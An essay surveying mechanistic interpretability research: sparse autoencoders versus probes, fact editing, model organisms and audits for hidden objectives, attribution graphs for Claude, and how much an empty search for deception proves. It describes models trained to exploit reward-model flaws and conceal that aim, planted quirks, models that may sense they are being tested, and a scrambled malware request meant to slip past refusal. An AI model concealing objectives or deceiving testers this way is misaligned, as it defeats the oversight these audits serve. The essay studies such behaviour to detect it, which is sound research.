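SAEs also had almost no chance to do better on this task, because no method can noticeably beat 0.999, so the result could show only that they were unnecessary. The linear probe that won had benefited from SAEs. An early version of the data contained questions only among the harmless prompts, and the researchers noticed this because an SAE feature for question marks separated the two classes so well. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe could not learn them.

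### Concepts that nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that all these tests use SAEs for the wrong purpose, because the researcher already knows the concept and can collect examples of it or write a prompt about it. They expect SAEs to do worse than probes and prompting in such tests. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a probe on that activation has more information to use, and developers train models to follow prompts.

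On this view, an SAE has an advantage when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, because it provides a long list of candidates that she can search for the ones that matter. Peng and colleagues give the example of finding out what makes people click on news headlines. A probe can predict clicks, but it doesn't produce possible reasons for them, such as surprise. They also cite Anthropic's work on tracing which concepts a model represents while it adds numbers or plans a line of verse.

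The distinction fits most of the evidence, including the question marks that Smith and colleagues had not thought to look for. But simple methods can lead to discoveries too. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed from an SAE feature that texts written by ChatGPT in one dataset usually ended with a full stop, while those by people more often ended with a space. They then ran the ordinary classifier for the same task on 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text. It responded most strongly to punctuation, which would have led them to the same flaw.

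Similar results came from a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One SAE feature contradicted many of the labels, often correctly. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the vote contradicted a quarter of the labels. Logistic regression also exposed mislabelled sentences, but on the disputed sentences the single feature matched the vote considerably more often. The two methods had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse on those whose labels were correct.

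This kind of discovery also requires less of an SAE than explaining a model does. If a feature suggests that surprise attracts readers, a researcher can test that hypothesis on readers, whether or not the language model ever used the feature. Smith and colleagues similarly describe SAEs as useful for investigating datasets as much as models. Peng and colleagues therefore give a good reason to keep using SAEs, but their main example doesn't support the claim that features are the units in which the model computes. Anthropic's tracing work would support that claim if the interventions confirm the concepts it identifies.

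### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Editing a model's stored facts is among the best-known applications of mechanistic interpretability. Orgad and colleagues list it as a case where an insight into models led to a precise and tested action. The insight was that blocks of neurons store facts somewhat like a dictionary, in which a pattern for the subject retrieves information about it. ROME's developers used causal tracing to find where this happens, and edited a weight matrix in that region.

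Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the location mattered. Causal tracing resembles activation patching. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject, so that the model no longer recognises it, and then restores the original activations at one point to see how much of the right answer returns:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

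Here p is the probability of the right answer. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise lowered this to 0.001. If restoring the blocks of neurons around some layer raised the probability to 0.6, the tracing effect there would be 0.65, and one would infer that those blocks retrieve much of the fact.

The success of an edit has a similar measure, based on the probability q of the new, false answer:

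rewrite score = (q_after − q_before) / (1 − q_before)

An edit that raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.90. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, layers with a high tracing effect for a fact should also have a high rewrite score for it.

Hase and colleagues found almost no such relation across 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits, the correlation was −0.13. Across nine layers, the choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent. Tests with other editing methods, models and datasets gave similar results.

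ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Most of that variation probably lies between the last layer and the others, so the figure of 94.7 percent is less striking than it looks. ROME's success at nearly every layer better supports a different criticism. Researchers had often used successful edits to confirm where a model stores a fact, but an edit that works at almost any layer cannot show this. Makelov and colleagues found that such an edit is approximately equivalent to patching an idle path, which suggests one way it could succeed somewhere the fact isn't stored.

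Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to resemble tracing more closely. In one version, they kept the noise on the subject and edited the weights to make the model give the right answer despite it. Tracing results predicted editing success to some extent, but the choice of layer predicted it much better. They still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to study where information is, but they object to the assumption that the place where a model stores a fact is also the best place to override it.

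*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines the reverse inference, from a successful edit to a location. Editing methods have multiplied, and Orgad and colleagues cite some from 2025 that build on SAEs. Their view is compatible with Hase's result. The idea of neuron blocks as dictionaries may have helped people design a good edit, even though tracing a particular fact does not tell them which layer to change. A successful edit would then give some support to the general idea, but very little to any claim about where one fact is.

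### Do explanations make people overconfident?

An explanation could also be useful by helping people understand a system, but the worry is that they will only feel they understand it. Most of the evidence comes from simpler kinds of explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people explanations of two simple models, a decision tree and a logistic regression. The models were transparent enough that every explanation was true. Participants judged one statement that followed from the explanation and another that went beyond it, and rated their confidence.

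The explanations that people understood best, including one that listed how important each input was, were also the ones they most often read too much into. People who drew unfounded conclusions were more confident than those who recognised that the explanation didn't settle the matter. For statements that did follow from the explanation, though, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't.

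*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, November 2026) presents a web page where people without a technical background can run activation patching on a model with 70 billion parameters. The page shows the words closest to each internal state. Users can drag a state from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower onto a sentence about the Colosseum and see the model's answer change from Rome to Paris.

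They randomly assigned 61 people to use either this tool or Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the parts of a transformer. Afterwards, everyone took a 13-question test on how language models produce text and rated their own understanding of the same topics.

| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 57% | 67% |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
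| Topics on which self-rating exceeded accuracy | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

People who used patching rated themselves slightly higher and got fewer answers right, which looks like overconfidence, but the data are too thin to establish it. The difference in test scores was 1.22 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.78 in its favour to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, so it could be chance, as could the difference in self-ratings. Counting the topics where self-rating exceeds accuracy requires treating a rating of 3 out of 5 as equivalent to 50 percent, which Lincroft and colleagues say they did for display. In both groups, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher. Nobody took the test beforehand, so the study can't show how much either group learned.

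The questions also did not concern patching. They covered general matters, such as whether a confident answer is a correct one, so someone could learn a lot about a particular prediction without getting better at answering them. PatchLens users were much more willing to experiment. Twenty-one of 32 wrote a prompt from scratch, compared with one of 29 in the other group. PatchLens users also found the work less demanding.

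An earlier workshop by the same team even suggests the opposite. Before the team designed PatchLens, thirteen philosophy students used a programming notebook to display a model's internal states as words. Those who had been most confident that they could explain how a model produces text came away less confident. One student said the results had revealed their own confusion about transformers. So there is good evidence that people read too much into simple explanations, but no clear evidence yet that mechanistic ones have the same effect on the public. Neither study's subjects were researchers, who draw most of the conclusions in this field.

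### Why a correct explanation can lose

Prompting is a strong baseline for steering because it uses the model's own mechanisms without anyone having to find them. Its success is therefore no evidence against an account of those mechanisms. For example, the account of the two-head circuit that completes repeated sequences is one of the best-supported explanations in the field, yet a method based on it would lose to prompting on a steering benchmark. The easiest way to make a model continue A B C A B with C is to type A B C A B, and this prompt works because the heads do what the explanation describes.

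Doing worse than a simpler method is evidence against an explanation only if the explanation implied that it would do better. Smith and colleagues did make such a prediction. They reasoned that if features were the concepts the model uses, a probe built on a few of them should hold up better on new jailbreaks, but it held up worse. That is evidence against either the features or the reasoning, and they later doubted the reasoning. The feature for living rooms is a clearer case, because its label implied that it would respond to living rooms in general, but it failed on the first French sentence. The researchers could have found that error without comparing the feature to any other method.

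## From planted test cases to large deployed models

A feature labelled "living rooms" is easy to test, because anyone can check whether a French sentence mentions a living room. Testing an explanation of why a model deceives or flatters people is much harder, since nobody knows the true cause. To avoid this problem, researchers can train a behaviour into a model and ask someone else to find it. They call the result a model organism, after the flies and mice biologists breed for experiments. Researchers can check the findings against what they planted, which they can't do with a deployed model, but success on a model organism carries over to deployed models only if planted behaviours resemble those that arise from ordinary training.

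### A hidden objective and four teams

In the best-known trial of this kind, published in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a model. Companies train chatbots partly with reward models, which score answers in place of human raters and have flaws that a chatbot can learn to exploit. They trained the model to produce whatever reward models supposedly scored highly, such as chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data identified the objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, failed to.

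The successful teams used several techniques, and inspecting which SAE features were active was one that helped. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that some of them used interpretability tools productively. The exercise does not show how much these tools added, because the team that failed lacked the training data as well as the weights, and anyone with the data could search it for signs of the objective without looking inside the model.

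*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines a model with the same kind of objective. When a user asked for the top law schools, the model listed five and then changed the subject. It recommended calling 911 after witnessing a crime in 42 percent of the continuations and urged the user to vote in 56 percent. Suppressing the features related to reward-model flaws cut these figures to 6 and 0 percent. The researchers were surprised to find the same features active in every conversation between a user and the assistant. This makes such an objective easier to find, since an auditor can notice the out-of-place concept in any conversation.

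### One quirk, many ways to plant it

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether a tool's success depends on how researchers plant a behaviour. They trained 61 models of about a billion parameters, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever military matters came up.

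Researchers usually plant a quirk by training a finished chatbot further on example conversations, or on invented documents that convey the quirk indirectly. Szablewski and colleagues used both methods, as well as preference training, which presents pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. They tried all three with and without unrelated text mixed in. Their most realistic method altered the data for one of the original training stages of OLMo, a model with a fully public training pipeline, so that the model learned the quirk along with everything else. For each quirk, they adjusted the training until the models showed it about equally often. Otherwise a tool might have done better on one model because its quirk was stronger.

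They then tried four techniques on prompts unrelated to the quirk. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens shows which words an activation from the middle of a network would make most likely at the output, and the Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for how representations change between layers. For steering, they magnified the average difference between the altered model and the original, then had a language model guess the quirk from the resulting text. They had also tried SAEs but left them out of the main results because the SAEs gave little valid signal.

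The table shows how often the activation oracles led to the right quirk. In distillation, a new model built on a different base model learns the quirk only from the first model's answers.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, within an original training stage | 10.8% |
| Distillation from a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
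| Distillation from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a model trained on preferences | 5.6% |

The success rate therefore depended heavily on a choice that doesn't change how often the model shows the quirk. The realistic method and distillation tended to produce models whose quirks were hard to find, but no other simple rule predicted which models would be hard. The ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk, the technique and sometimes the base model. Mixing in unrelated text, which earlier work had recommended to make quirks less conspicuous, made the quirk clearly harder to find in two of eight comparisons using activation oracles, made it clearly easier to find in two, and made little difference in four. Shuffling the order of the training data hardly mattered for the cake quirk, the only one checked, so the large differences were not just noise from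 training.

The strongest results also came from comparing the altered model with the one it was made from. A company auditing its newest model often has no version that differs only in the suspected behaviour. The experiment also used billion-parameter models that favour Italian food, which are very different from a large model that deceives people, so it cannot show whether a serious behaviour would be easier or harder to find.

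Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, suggest that part of the variation comes from training damage. (This is not the Wang who led the indirect-object circuit work.) They re-examined 80 models from another collection, each of which follows a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models' chat ability had fallen to 86 percent of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. One had learned to answer only yes or no, even when asked for a reason. An auditor who questions such a model will do badly, so an interpretability tool will look better by comparison than it would on an undamaged model.

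Wang and colleagues retrained the models with preference pairs, which repaired much of the damage. The logit lens tended to improve most at revealing the rule where general knowledge and chat ability improved most. They found a similar pattern in 19 models from the Lottery collection, with a correlation of 0.76 between general knowledge and how much the logit lens revealed. This seems to conflict with the finding that realistic training hides quirks, but that finding rested mainly on activation oracles and steering. Szablewski and colleagues had already noticed that the logit lens was an exception for the Italian food quirk.

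In a new set of 163 models with planted medical biases, the relation was less regular. Among models biased by patients' race, those with better medical knowledge revealed more of the bias through the Jacobian lens. Among those biased by gender, the ones with better chat ability revealed less. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that restoring a model's abilities causes a tool to work better. Their practical suggestion is to blend the altered weights with the original ones:

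W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_altered

The model has the full alteration at q = 1 and none of it at q = 0. In one model with an age bias, lowering q to 0.8 left the bias at full strength. Lowering it further restored most of the lost medical accuracy but weakened the bias. Better model organisms would make the tests fairer, but they would still contain planted behaviours.

### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

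In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary models instead. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a piece of code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down, and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared once in 30 responses, so the names had apparently caused the error.

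They automated this kind of investigation. The model under study answered thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, picked out odd behaviour and ran 10 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour then occurred. They turned the experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims were plausible because they came from ideas that Claude had chosen to test.

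A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to an interpretability tool. Karvonen and colleagues chose three tools that had helped auditors find planted behaviours: activation oracles, SAEs with labelled features, and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes each activation in ordinary English. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. As in the detection tests, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

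| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result held when the model under study was Qwen3-8B or a reasoning model. When Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and the amount of output per call, every change in Opus's score was between −0.012 and +0.004. They also saw no gain when they gave Opus the autoencoder's description of every token in short conversations, in case it had been choosing the wrong ones. They got no improvement from rewriting the prompts by hand, having another model, Claude Fable 5, optimise them overnight, or dropping the filters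 that had removed vague or confounded claims.

The predictors paid attention to the tools. In one case, Gemma had to choose a channel on the streaming site Twitch and picked "xqc", a default value that appeared in the description of an unrelated function. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the tool, it had leaned towards the right answer. In another case, the descriptions correctly showed that Gemma had memorised an explanation for a snippet of code and would repeat it in any context. Overall, the autoencoder made the predictor more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. The predictor's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that had an effect and rose from 74 to 81 percent on those that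 didn't.

The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they stated the causal link between the two for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Vaguer hints of the link were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already infer from the conversation.

Karvonen and colleagues think this explains the contrast with planted behaviours. An auditor looking for a word that a model has been trained to conceal can read the activations at the start of its reply and pick out a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt. The names "max" and "min" appear there, so finding them in the activations doesn't show that they caused the error. The researchers can't tell whether activations lack the causal information or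 current tools fail to extract it.

The result covers only predictors that could read activations but not change them, because patching or steering the model would have come close to running the experiment whose outcome they had to predict. This rule excluded the interventions that Barez and colleagues require before they call an analysis mechanistic. Nobody knows how high a perfect predictor could score, so there may have been less room for improvement than it appears from the scores. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that in practice anyone with access to the model could edit the prompt and check the outcome, but they argue that a tool's failure where the answer can be checked is still a bad sign for cases where it can't.

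### Tracing an answer through Claude

Activations alone may not contain the link between a cause and its effect, but a map of how features influence one another should. Lindsey and colleagues drew such maps, called attribution graphs, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that Anthropic was then selling as its fast, inexpensive option. They first trained a replacement for the model's blocks of neurons, made of 30 million features. In a graph for a particular prompt, the arrow from one feature to another has the strength

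contribution = (activity of the first feature) × (weight between them)

and the contributions reaching a feature add up to its total input. If "Texas" is active at strength 2 and its weight to "say Austin" is 0.5, it contributes 1.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from there, together with "capital", to "Austin". It also had a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the two-step path in the real model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features that they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". They also found, less expectedly, that after a line of rhyming verse ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the next line had begun. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a line that led naturally to "habit".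 They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

These are some of the best results on a model that people actually used. Lindsey and colleagues openly say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from that quarter. That figure is a rough estimate based on the researchers' own satisfaction rather than a measure of accuracy. Even in the successful cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The interventions are stronger evidence, particularly those that changed the answer in the way the graph implied. The way the team intervened guaranteed some of the effects on intermediate features, so those effects count for less.

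In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe where their method fails. Its graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moves between tokens but not why. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led the model to answer "Sally". The method entirely misses the two-head circuit behind this kind of repetition. It also can't explain how the model picks the correct option in a multiple-choice question, which depends on attention too.

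Other information disappears because the replacement is imperfect. In a smaller research model, the largest replacement matched the original's next token only half the time, on a test that left out the easiest predictions. To make each graph match the real model exactly, the researchers add "error nodes" that supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. Nobody can interpret these nodes. In one case, Claude refused a request for password-stealing software that a user had disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly everything the graph contained for the scrambled words was error, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

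Inactive features can also matter. Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names switch off. Explaining why it invents an answer about someone requires knowing why those features were inactive, but the graphs contain only active features unless the researcher already suspects which others to include. Features can also be too specific. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They grouped features by hand to deal with this, which helps the reader but adds another judgement that could be wrong. When they compared the replacement model's predictions with the effects of interventions, the predictions were reasonably good a few layers after the intervention but much worse many layers after it.

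### A web agent that invents buttons

Each of Claude's graphs explains one token, but people increasingly use models as agents that take many steps in a row, where an error at one step may have begun several steps earlier. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B that carries out tasks on live websites. At each step the agent must choose from a list of possible actions, but in 32.6 percent of 2,071 steps it chose an action that wasn't on the list. Often it tried to type into a search box that the page didn't have, as if it had settled on a plan without checking whether the site allowed it.

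A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these errors before the agent had written anything, with a score of 0.80 on the same scale as the detection scores. Steering along a probe direction at a later point corrected up to 85 percent of the errors but made 7 percent of the valid actions invalid. If those rates held for every step, the share of invalid actions would fall from about 33 percent to about 10 percent. This is a larger practical effect than most interpretability studies report.

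The direction did not lead to an explanation of the errors. When the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in the original data format, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. The direction had evidently picked up something about the format along with the error. The search for a circuit was less successful still. The best combination found in an extensive search, amplifying all the attention heads in one layer and weakening three blocks of neurons, corrected 8.9 percent of the errors. Disrupting single components could make the agent fail, but often by producing gibberish, which is not how it fails on its own. The features from a ready-made SAE had no clear connection with the behaviour.

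Activation patching confirmed that the list of actions influenced the agent's choice, but it didn't show which property of the list caused the agent's errors. Patching works best with two prompts that differ in one respect, but two steps of a web task differ in the page, the goal and everything the agent has done so far. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make matched pairs by deleting the valid action the agent had chosen. The agent then invented an action in only 38 percent of cases, and after that single step the two runs had diverged too far to compare. Scrambling the list didn't always have an effect, because in half of the valid steps the agent had used the same element before and could copy it from its own history.

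These errors are by definition actions that are not on the list, so a short program that checks each chosen action against the list would catch all of them. The reason to study the agent's internals is therefore that an explanation might apply to failures no program can recognise, but this study did not show this. It covers one small model and one kind of mistake. Still, the obstacles researchers faced, such as long histories and the lack of matched prompts, come more from the task than from the model, so they would probably arise with a larger agent too.

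### What developers use the tools for

Anthropic has used interpretability tools to assess models before release. According to Karvonen and colleagues, its published assessments of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 applied these tools to questions that a model's outputs can't settle. These included whether a model suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested, whether it was reasoning about how its answer would be graded, and whether it had negative emotions that it did not express. Nobody knows the correct answers to these questions, so the tools' error rate on them is unknown, and Anthropic mostly hedges about how far to trust the results.

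Developers could also use the tools to suggest explanations and then test those explanations by other means, in which case occasional mistakes would matter less. The researchers who built the natural-language autoencoder described four such cases. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models descriptions of the four behaviours but no access to activations, and asked for the five most likely causes. For every behaviour, each model named the right cause in its first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts.

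This weakens the claim that the tool found something nobody would have thought of. But a list of guesses doesn't identify the right one. The researchers who wrote the descriptions also already knew the answers, which may have influenced what they mentioned. If a good guess is usually available, researchers mainly lack evidence that distinguishes it from the others, and the three tools failed to provide that evidence in the prediction test.

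### What an empty search is worth

Suppose a developer searches a model for a deceptive mechanism before release and finds none. How reassuring this is depends on the chance that the search would have found one. Let p be the probability, before the search, that such a mechanism exists, and let d be the chance of detecting it if it does. If the search never raises a false alarm, then after it comes back empty the probability is

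p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With p at 10 percent and d at 25 percent, the result is 7.7 percent, so the developer has learned very little. With d at 95 percent, it is about 0.6 percent. Discovering a single well-tested mechanism, however, can establish that a problem exists even if the rest of the model remains unexplored. For example, the teams that found the hidden objective did not need to understand everything else in the model.

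Nobody knows the value of d for a real model, but there are reasons to think it is low. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would put the share found at 3 percent or less. The features not yet found are also unlikely to be a random sample. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data, most SAE designs recovered mainly the most common directions, and a model may use a deceptive mechanism only rarely. The graph was also least informative on the scrambled request for malware, an unusual input of the kind that attackers write.

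Lindsey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own method. They see a "very significant likelihood" that it would miss the computation that matters for safety, and think that finding nothing should lower one's estimate of the danger only modestly. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Examining more of the model would raise d only if the tool could recognise the mechanism. A complete list of features would not be enough if the labels were wrong or the deception lay in how harmless-looking features combine.

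### Is the goal attainable?

In a 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that these failures were to be expected. They describe AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the important properties belong to the whole. Meteorologists don't track individual molecules, and psychologists don't explain decisions neuron by neuron. They suggest that if a short explanation could be true of a huge model, engineers could have built a far smaller model instead.

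They argue more specifically that short explanations tend to leave out the unusual cases for which the model needed its complexity, and that dangerous behaviour is likely to appear in those cases. The evidence on new inputs fits this argument well. They also give an example from Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers spent months identifying the parts of the model involved in one task, but those parts accounted for less of its behaviour when the format of the task changed slightly.

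Amodei's essay, published a month before theirs, begins with why interpretability is needed. A model that deceives people will also deceive a tester, so observing its behaviour can't settle whether it is deceptive. Developers can find jailbreaks only by stumbling on them, but a good enough view of the internals might let them block jailbreaks systematically. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of problems, and he bet strongly that researchers would have one within five to ten years. He worried that very powerful AI might arrive first, as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

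He was optimistic because recent progress had been fast, including the first circuits found in large models and the audit of the hidden objective. The experiments of 2026 weaken the second example. The audit showed that tools can help people find a planted objective, but it now looks as if a good part of that success came from the planting. With 2027 a few weeks away, no published test shows tools detecting most problems in a deployed model. His longer forecast is still open. His argument that behaviour alone can't rule out deception doesn't depend on either date, but it only establishes that another method is needed, not that interpretability will work.

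Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument also has gaps. Amodei's scan would not have to explain an entire model, just as a doctor can find a tumour without understanding the brain. The comparison with the weather supports their argument less than it seems to, because forecasters rely on equations for heat and pressure that physicists can derive from the behaviour of molecules. Their claim that the returns have been close to zero is also harder to defend now that researchers have replaced a model's internal representation of Texas with that of California and changed its answer to Sacramento.

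They propose studying models from the top down, by looking for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and then strengthening or suppressing those patterns. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, which does not require explaining individual circuits. The direction that corrected 85 percent of the web agent's errors was a pattern of this kind, but it lost much of its effect when the researchers changed the format of a list.

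## How available tools shape the research questions

Patching was poorly suited to the web agent that Aghzal and colleagues studied. It would have been easier to apply to GPT-2 completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some critics think too many researchers choose the easier option. In their view, researchers know most about whatever their tools handle well, and would be asking different questions if other tools had been developed first.

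### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that some research ideas win because they suit the available hardware and software, and that a good idea can look like a failure for decades because it doesn't.

Deep neural networks are her most striking case. By 1989 researchers had backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each weight, and had combined it with the convolutional design that image classifiers later used, but deep networks took decades more to become widely accepted. Training them consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, and the processors of the time were bad at many multiplications at once. Graphics chips, developed for video games and animation, were good at it, and researchers began to use them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A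 year later another group reported doing the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suit logical rules. Neural networks were hard to build in these languages, so most people building them used lower-level languages instead. Hooker thinks rule-based AI stayed popular for so long partly because it fitted LISP and Prolog well.

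Hooker's definition already includes software, so interpretability doesn't need a separate "hardware-software lottery". But her cases are about methods for building AI, so applying the idea to methods for understanding AI extends it. She was also mainly concerned with which answers win, while critics of interpretability are at least as concerned with which questions people ask. Both versions of the idea are hard to test. Hooker concedes that nobody can easily work out how a neglected idea would have done on different hardware.

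### How a tool can narrow the choice of topic

Patching works best when two prompts match position by position. In "2 * (3 + 5) =" and "3 * (2 + 1) =", the closing bracket is the seventh symbol in both, so a researcher who suspects that the model stores the inner sum there knows where to copy from and to. In "(1 + 2) * (3 + 5) =", the corresponding bracket is the eleventh symbol, and the researcher also has to decide which of the two inner sums the hypothesis is about. The simplest solution is to leave such problems out, which makes the hypothesis more likely to pass the test. The need for matched prompts also favours tasks whose prompts are easy to generate from a template, such as completing a name, a year or a sum.

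Measuring a circuit by the margin between a right and a wrong next word adds another restriction, because the text must have a point where one word is right, as "Mary" is at the end of the sentence about the drink. A misleading paragraph may have no such point, because every sentence in it can be true. Orgad and colleagues note that many mechanistic studies of language models look only at the next token, although people use these models to write long answers. They value the simple settings as controlled tests but doubt that the findings will always carry over. They also cite work from 2025 that extends circuit discovery to inputs of different lengths, which should reduce the need for matched prompts.

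SAEs don't need matched prompts, but using them assumes that concepts are directions. Suppose a model arranges the days of the week on a circle. An SAE might learn one entry for each day, and the labels could all be accurate and the reconstruction good. A researcher reading the list would have no particular reason to ask whether the days form a circle, or whether the model moves around it to get from Friday to Monday.

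Newer tools often keep this kind of assumption because it is convenient. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improvement to the Jacobian lens, one of the tools that Szablewski and colleagues tried on planted quirks. The original lens averages measurements from many token positions with equal weight, although some are very noisy. The new version groups similar activations, makes a separate estimate for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. The result is still one linear map per layer, so anyone using the old lens can switch to the new one without changing anything else.

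Ayonrinde and Lindsey also released their code, a set of finished lenses and an online demonstration on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. This is good scientific practice and lets outsiders check the work. Researchers whose question doesn't depend on a particular model can start at once with the finished lenses, while those who need a model without them have to compute the lenses first.

Critics of the tools face the same incentive. AxBench and the later reply defending SAE steering both used Google's Gemma Scope SAEs. AxBench took its concepts from those SAEs' labels, so it could not measure how often the SAEs lacked a concept.

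Limited access to models further narrows the questions researchers can study. Orgad and colleagues point out that researchers often justify interpretability by the dangers of the most powerful models, but most of their methods need the weights, which the owners of those models usually keep private. Staff at Anthropic can trace an answer through Claude, but outside researchers have to trust the result or study a smaller model. Studying how a mechanism forms during training depends even more on what developers release, so researchers use Pythia and OLMo for this work.

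### The SAE wave

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) predate the language models they are now used to explain. Andrew Ng described a version in course notes in 2011, and in 2017 another group used one to find interpretable components in word vectors, with much the same aim as current work. SAEs became the centre of the field in May 2024, when Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude. Anthropic had increased the activation of SAE features related to the Golden Gate Bridge, which made the model bring up the bridge in everything it wrote. Anthropic's original work did not compare this method with telling the model to keep mentioning the bridge.

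Christopher Potts, one of the researchers behind AxBench, recalls that for the next ten months many people said "mech-interp" and meant only SAEs. He often met junior researchers who could not think of any other approach. In August 2024 he publicly called the convergence on SAEs premature, arguing that they had no record of successes that would justify neglecting the alternatives. Potts has a stake in this debate because he has worked on causal methods such as DAS, which were among those alternatives.

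A large set of SAEs is also very expensive to make. Google reported that Gemma Scope took over 20 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3, which comes to about 6.3 × 10²² operations. Potts assumes a chip with a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, running at half of that, at a rental price of $1.20 to $2.00 an hour:

6.3 × 10²² ÷ 10¹⁴ = 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 175,000 hours

175,000 hours × $1.20 to $2.00 = $210,000 to $350,000

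This estimate leaves out the cost of running Gemma to produce the activations and of storing them, which took about 20 pebibytes (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes). Training may also have cost more than estimated, since Potts assumed fast 16-bit arithmetic but believes Google used slower 32-bit arithmetic.

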